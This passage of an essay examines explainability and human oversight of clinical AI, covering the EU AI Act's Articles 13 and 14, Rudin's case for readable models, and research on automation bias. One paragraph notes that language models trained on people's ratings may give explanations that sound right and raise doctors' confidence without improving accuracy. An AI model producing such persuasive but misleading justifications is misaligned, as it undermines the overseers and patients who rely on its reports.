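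The exemption is easier to defend as light regulation of low-risk software. Doctors also take advice from textbooks, which no regulator tests on patients first, and reviewing every program that looks up a guideline would delay useful tools. The criteria already exclude software that analyzes scans, supports urgent decisions or advises patients. This argument is reasonable if the software is low-risk, but the criteria are an imperfect test of risk, since a program that recommends chemotherapy drugs can qualify if it shows doctors the studies it used.

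### Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, requires other safeguards in addition to explanation. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy.

Article 13 requires these systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Deployers are the organisations or people, such as hospitals, that use a system in their work. The maker must give them instructions that cover the system's accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, include information that helps explain its output.

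Under Article 14, makers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, which the article calls "automation bias".

Awareness is a weak protection, since planted errors misled many of the physicians in Qazi's trial despite their training in AI. Article 14 calls for effective oversight, a higher standard than awareness, but it doesn't specify how many mistakes an overseer should catch or how to measure this. Technical standards could fill the gap, for instance by having makers test overseers on cases that include wrong advice.

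Those standards are late, which is one reason the EU gave for postponing the rules. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed them, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The table below shows the position in December 2026, including the new dates for high-risk systems from *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 |
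|---|---|
| US criteria for exempt software | Law since December 2016 |
| FDA guidance on those criteria | Final, but not binding |
| EU Articles 13 and 14, for uses such as hiring and education | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| EU Articles 13 and 14, for AI in regulated products | Apply from 2 August 2028 |

Articles 13 and 14 are therefore law, but makers of high-risk systems do not yet have to comply with them. Diagnostic software that counts as a medical device generally comes under the later date. The rules for such products may also change before then, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the formal text of the Omnibus, lets the European Commission limit particular requirements where product law already gives equal protection. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but the same regulation now only requires them to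 take measures to support that understanding.

### Readable models or tested performance

Critics of explanation disagree about what should replace it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls for models that people can read, instead of the usual practice of explaining a complicated model with a simpler one. She points out that the simpler model must sometimes be wrong about the original, or the original would be unnecessary. If the two agree in 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong about the other 10%, and a user cannot tell which cases those are. She also argues that readable models are often just as accurate when the data consist of meaningful items, such as a list of symptoms.

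*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a program from the 1990s that learned rules from hospital records. One rule was that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the records because hospitals treated those patients so intensively, but using the rule to decide whom to send home would have put them in danger. The researchers could see the problem because they could read the rule. They had also trained a more accurate neural network on the same data, but decided against using it on patients because it might have learned the same pattern, or others like it, without anyone noticing.

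Specialists found this mistake while examining the model before anyone used it. Doctors who see a readable model's advice during a shift have a different task, and some evidence suggests that readability can make it harder. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked members of the public to predict apartment prices with a model's help. Participants who could see a simple model's weights understood it better but did not follow it more appropriately. They were also worse at correcting its large mistakes, perhaps because the extra numbers distracted them. The result may not apply to doctors, who know far more about patients than these participants knew about apartments.

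The philosopher Alex John London would give priority to evidence that a system works. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieved pain, and they had good reason to, because it worked. If a hospital chose a less accurate program because its reasoning was easier to follow, some patients would be misdiagnosed as a result. The abdominal pain programs support London on this point, because their accuracy varied so much from one hospital to another.

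The asthma rule is a problem for this position because it would have passed a test of accuracy on past patients. Its predictions were right, but acting on them would have been dangerous. London wants developers to validate a system for its intended use, which here would mean testing decisions about whom to send home. Such a trial would be a proper safeguard, but it takes longer than reading a rule and exposes patients to the mistake while it runs. Hospitals can have both protections by asking specialists to read the model and then testing it.

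For generative AI, which produces new text or images, the FDA is considering an approach closer to London's. DHInsights, a health-technology site, reports on a discussion paper in which the agency doubts that methods designed for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" will suit these systems. One possible answer is to treat the software more like a person, by establishing that it is competent and then monitoring its work. The paper is not even draft guidance, according to FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way.

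### Explanations of individual decisions

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam make a narrower criticism in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021). They accept that explanations can help developers find faults across many cases, but doubt that doctors can use current methods to judge whether to trust a prediction about one patient. People who see a heat map, for example, tend to assume that the model found what they would have looked for themselves, so the map can reassure them without good reason. Jabbour's 2023 trial is consistent with this, since heat maps did little or nothing to protect clinicians from a biased model.

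This argument is strongest against explanations of how a model reached its answer, and weaker against evidence that a doctor can check independently of the model, such as the sources CORA links to. When CORA gave a wrong answer, physicians testing it rarely gave up their own right answer if they saw no source supporting CORA's, but they often did if a source seemed to support it. Even if a hospital followed Ghassemi and colleagues' advice to rely on thorough validation, a program that is right for 90% of patients would still be wrong for the rest, and doctors would have to decide whether to accept its answer for each patient.

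Ghassemi also contributed to a broader critique, *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, by Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026). They want qualified experts to certify AI systems by testing their predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. They do not criticize models that are readable from the start, so their argument does not rule out Rudin's proposal.

### Evidence that oversight works

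Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, doubts the abilities of human overseers as well as the value of explanations. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot do the oversight these policies require. Requiring it can then make matters worse by reassuring the public about software that may be faulty and shifting the blame for mistakes to the employees who were supposed to catch them. Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that people can oversee it, and that the public then get a chance to review the plan.

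Human oversight is popular. Bjelogrlic and colleagues held six workshops at Geneva University Hospitals with a panel that included clinicians, patients and students. The most important requirement was human review of automated decisions, chosen by 84% of participants. A briefing of up to 20 minutes on the capabilities and limits of explanation methods did not substantially change how much transparency participants wanted. The panel was small and its members had volunteered, but the result suggests that people would welcome human review whether or not it worked.

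Before a system goes into use, Green wants evidence of how many errors get past human oversight. He is not proposing to remove the doctors, and imperfect oversight can still do a lot of good. American doctors corrected most of the computer's false labels of atrial fibrillation, and without them many more people might have received unnecessary drugs.

A harder objection to answer is that the evidence is hard to collect. Testing whether an explanation halves over-reliance could take hundreds of readings with wrong advice, and these will accumulate slowly if the program is rarely wrong. Organisations can speed this up by planting errors. Airports already do this by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-ray pictures that security staff examine. A hospital could not safely plant errors for patients under treatment, but it could use past cases with known outcomes.

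### From diagnostic programs to current AI

Nobody has established that explanation failed with the older diagnostic programs, so their record can't support the argument that it should fail with modern AI too. That argument treats the older programs as the easy case because they were small, many of their explanations were faithful, and their users were trained for the same task. But no experiment has yet tested how doctors respond to wrong advice from a Bayesian network, and most of the known failures in everyday practice were failures of use.

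Current systems differ from the older ones in ways that could make oversight either harder or easier.

| | Older diagnostic programs | Many current AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Up to thousands of rules or probabilities | Millions or billions of learned numbers |
| Explanation | Often the calculation itself | Usually a separate estimate or generated text |
| Overseer | A doctor trained in the task | Sometimes a person who is worse at the task than the system |
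| Outcome | Often known after an operation or test | Sometimes never known |
| Data entry | Often several minutes of typing | Often automatic |
| Follow-up questions | A few fixed commands | Open conversation |

The difference in whether people learn the outcome matters most outside medicine. A surgeon who operates for appendicitis soon sees whether the appendix was inflamed, but a manager who accepts a program's advice to reject a job applicant will probably never learn how well that person would have done. Even learning the outcome may not help much, since feedback did not visibly improve the judgement of Choudhury's participants.

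Open conversation is an advantage over MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands. A doctor can ask a language model what counts against its diagnosis, as Miller and Masarie wanted doctors to do with QMR, and get an answer in seconds without typing in the whole case. However, developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which can reward explanations for sounding right, whereas MYCIN printed the same rule whether or not the doctor found it convincing. A longer conversation with a language model trained this way may make a doctor more confident without making the diagnosis more likely to be correct.

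Some lessons from the older systems carry over despite these differences. A system can list its true reasons without revealing a mistake in how it combined them, and this is at least as likely in a model with millions of interacting numbers as in a table of 20 weights. Experts can also miss a computer's error even when all the evidence is in front of them, as doctors did with ECGs. These findings justify testing an explanation before relying on it for safety. The old usage rates are a much poorer guide, since a doctor who skipped a six-minute consultation might well read advice that appears automatically. Error rates measured with GPs or radiologists also don't transfer to people who supervise hiring software or AI agents.

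The benefit of oversight also depends on the system's accuracy. In an invented example, an overseer corrects 75% of a program's wrong recommendations and replaces 2% of its right ones with wrong ones. If the program is right in 70% of 1,000 cases, the overseer corrects 225 mistakes and introduces 14. If it is right in 98%, the overseer corrects 15 and introduces about 20. The review may still be worthwhile if the mistakes it catches are more dangerous than the ones it adds. But an overseer who greatly improved a program of the 1980s could make a very accurate modern one slightly worse, and an explanation would help only if it made the overseer better at telling wrong recommendations from right ones.
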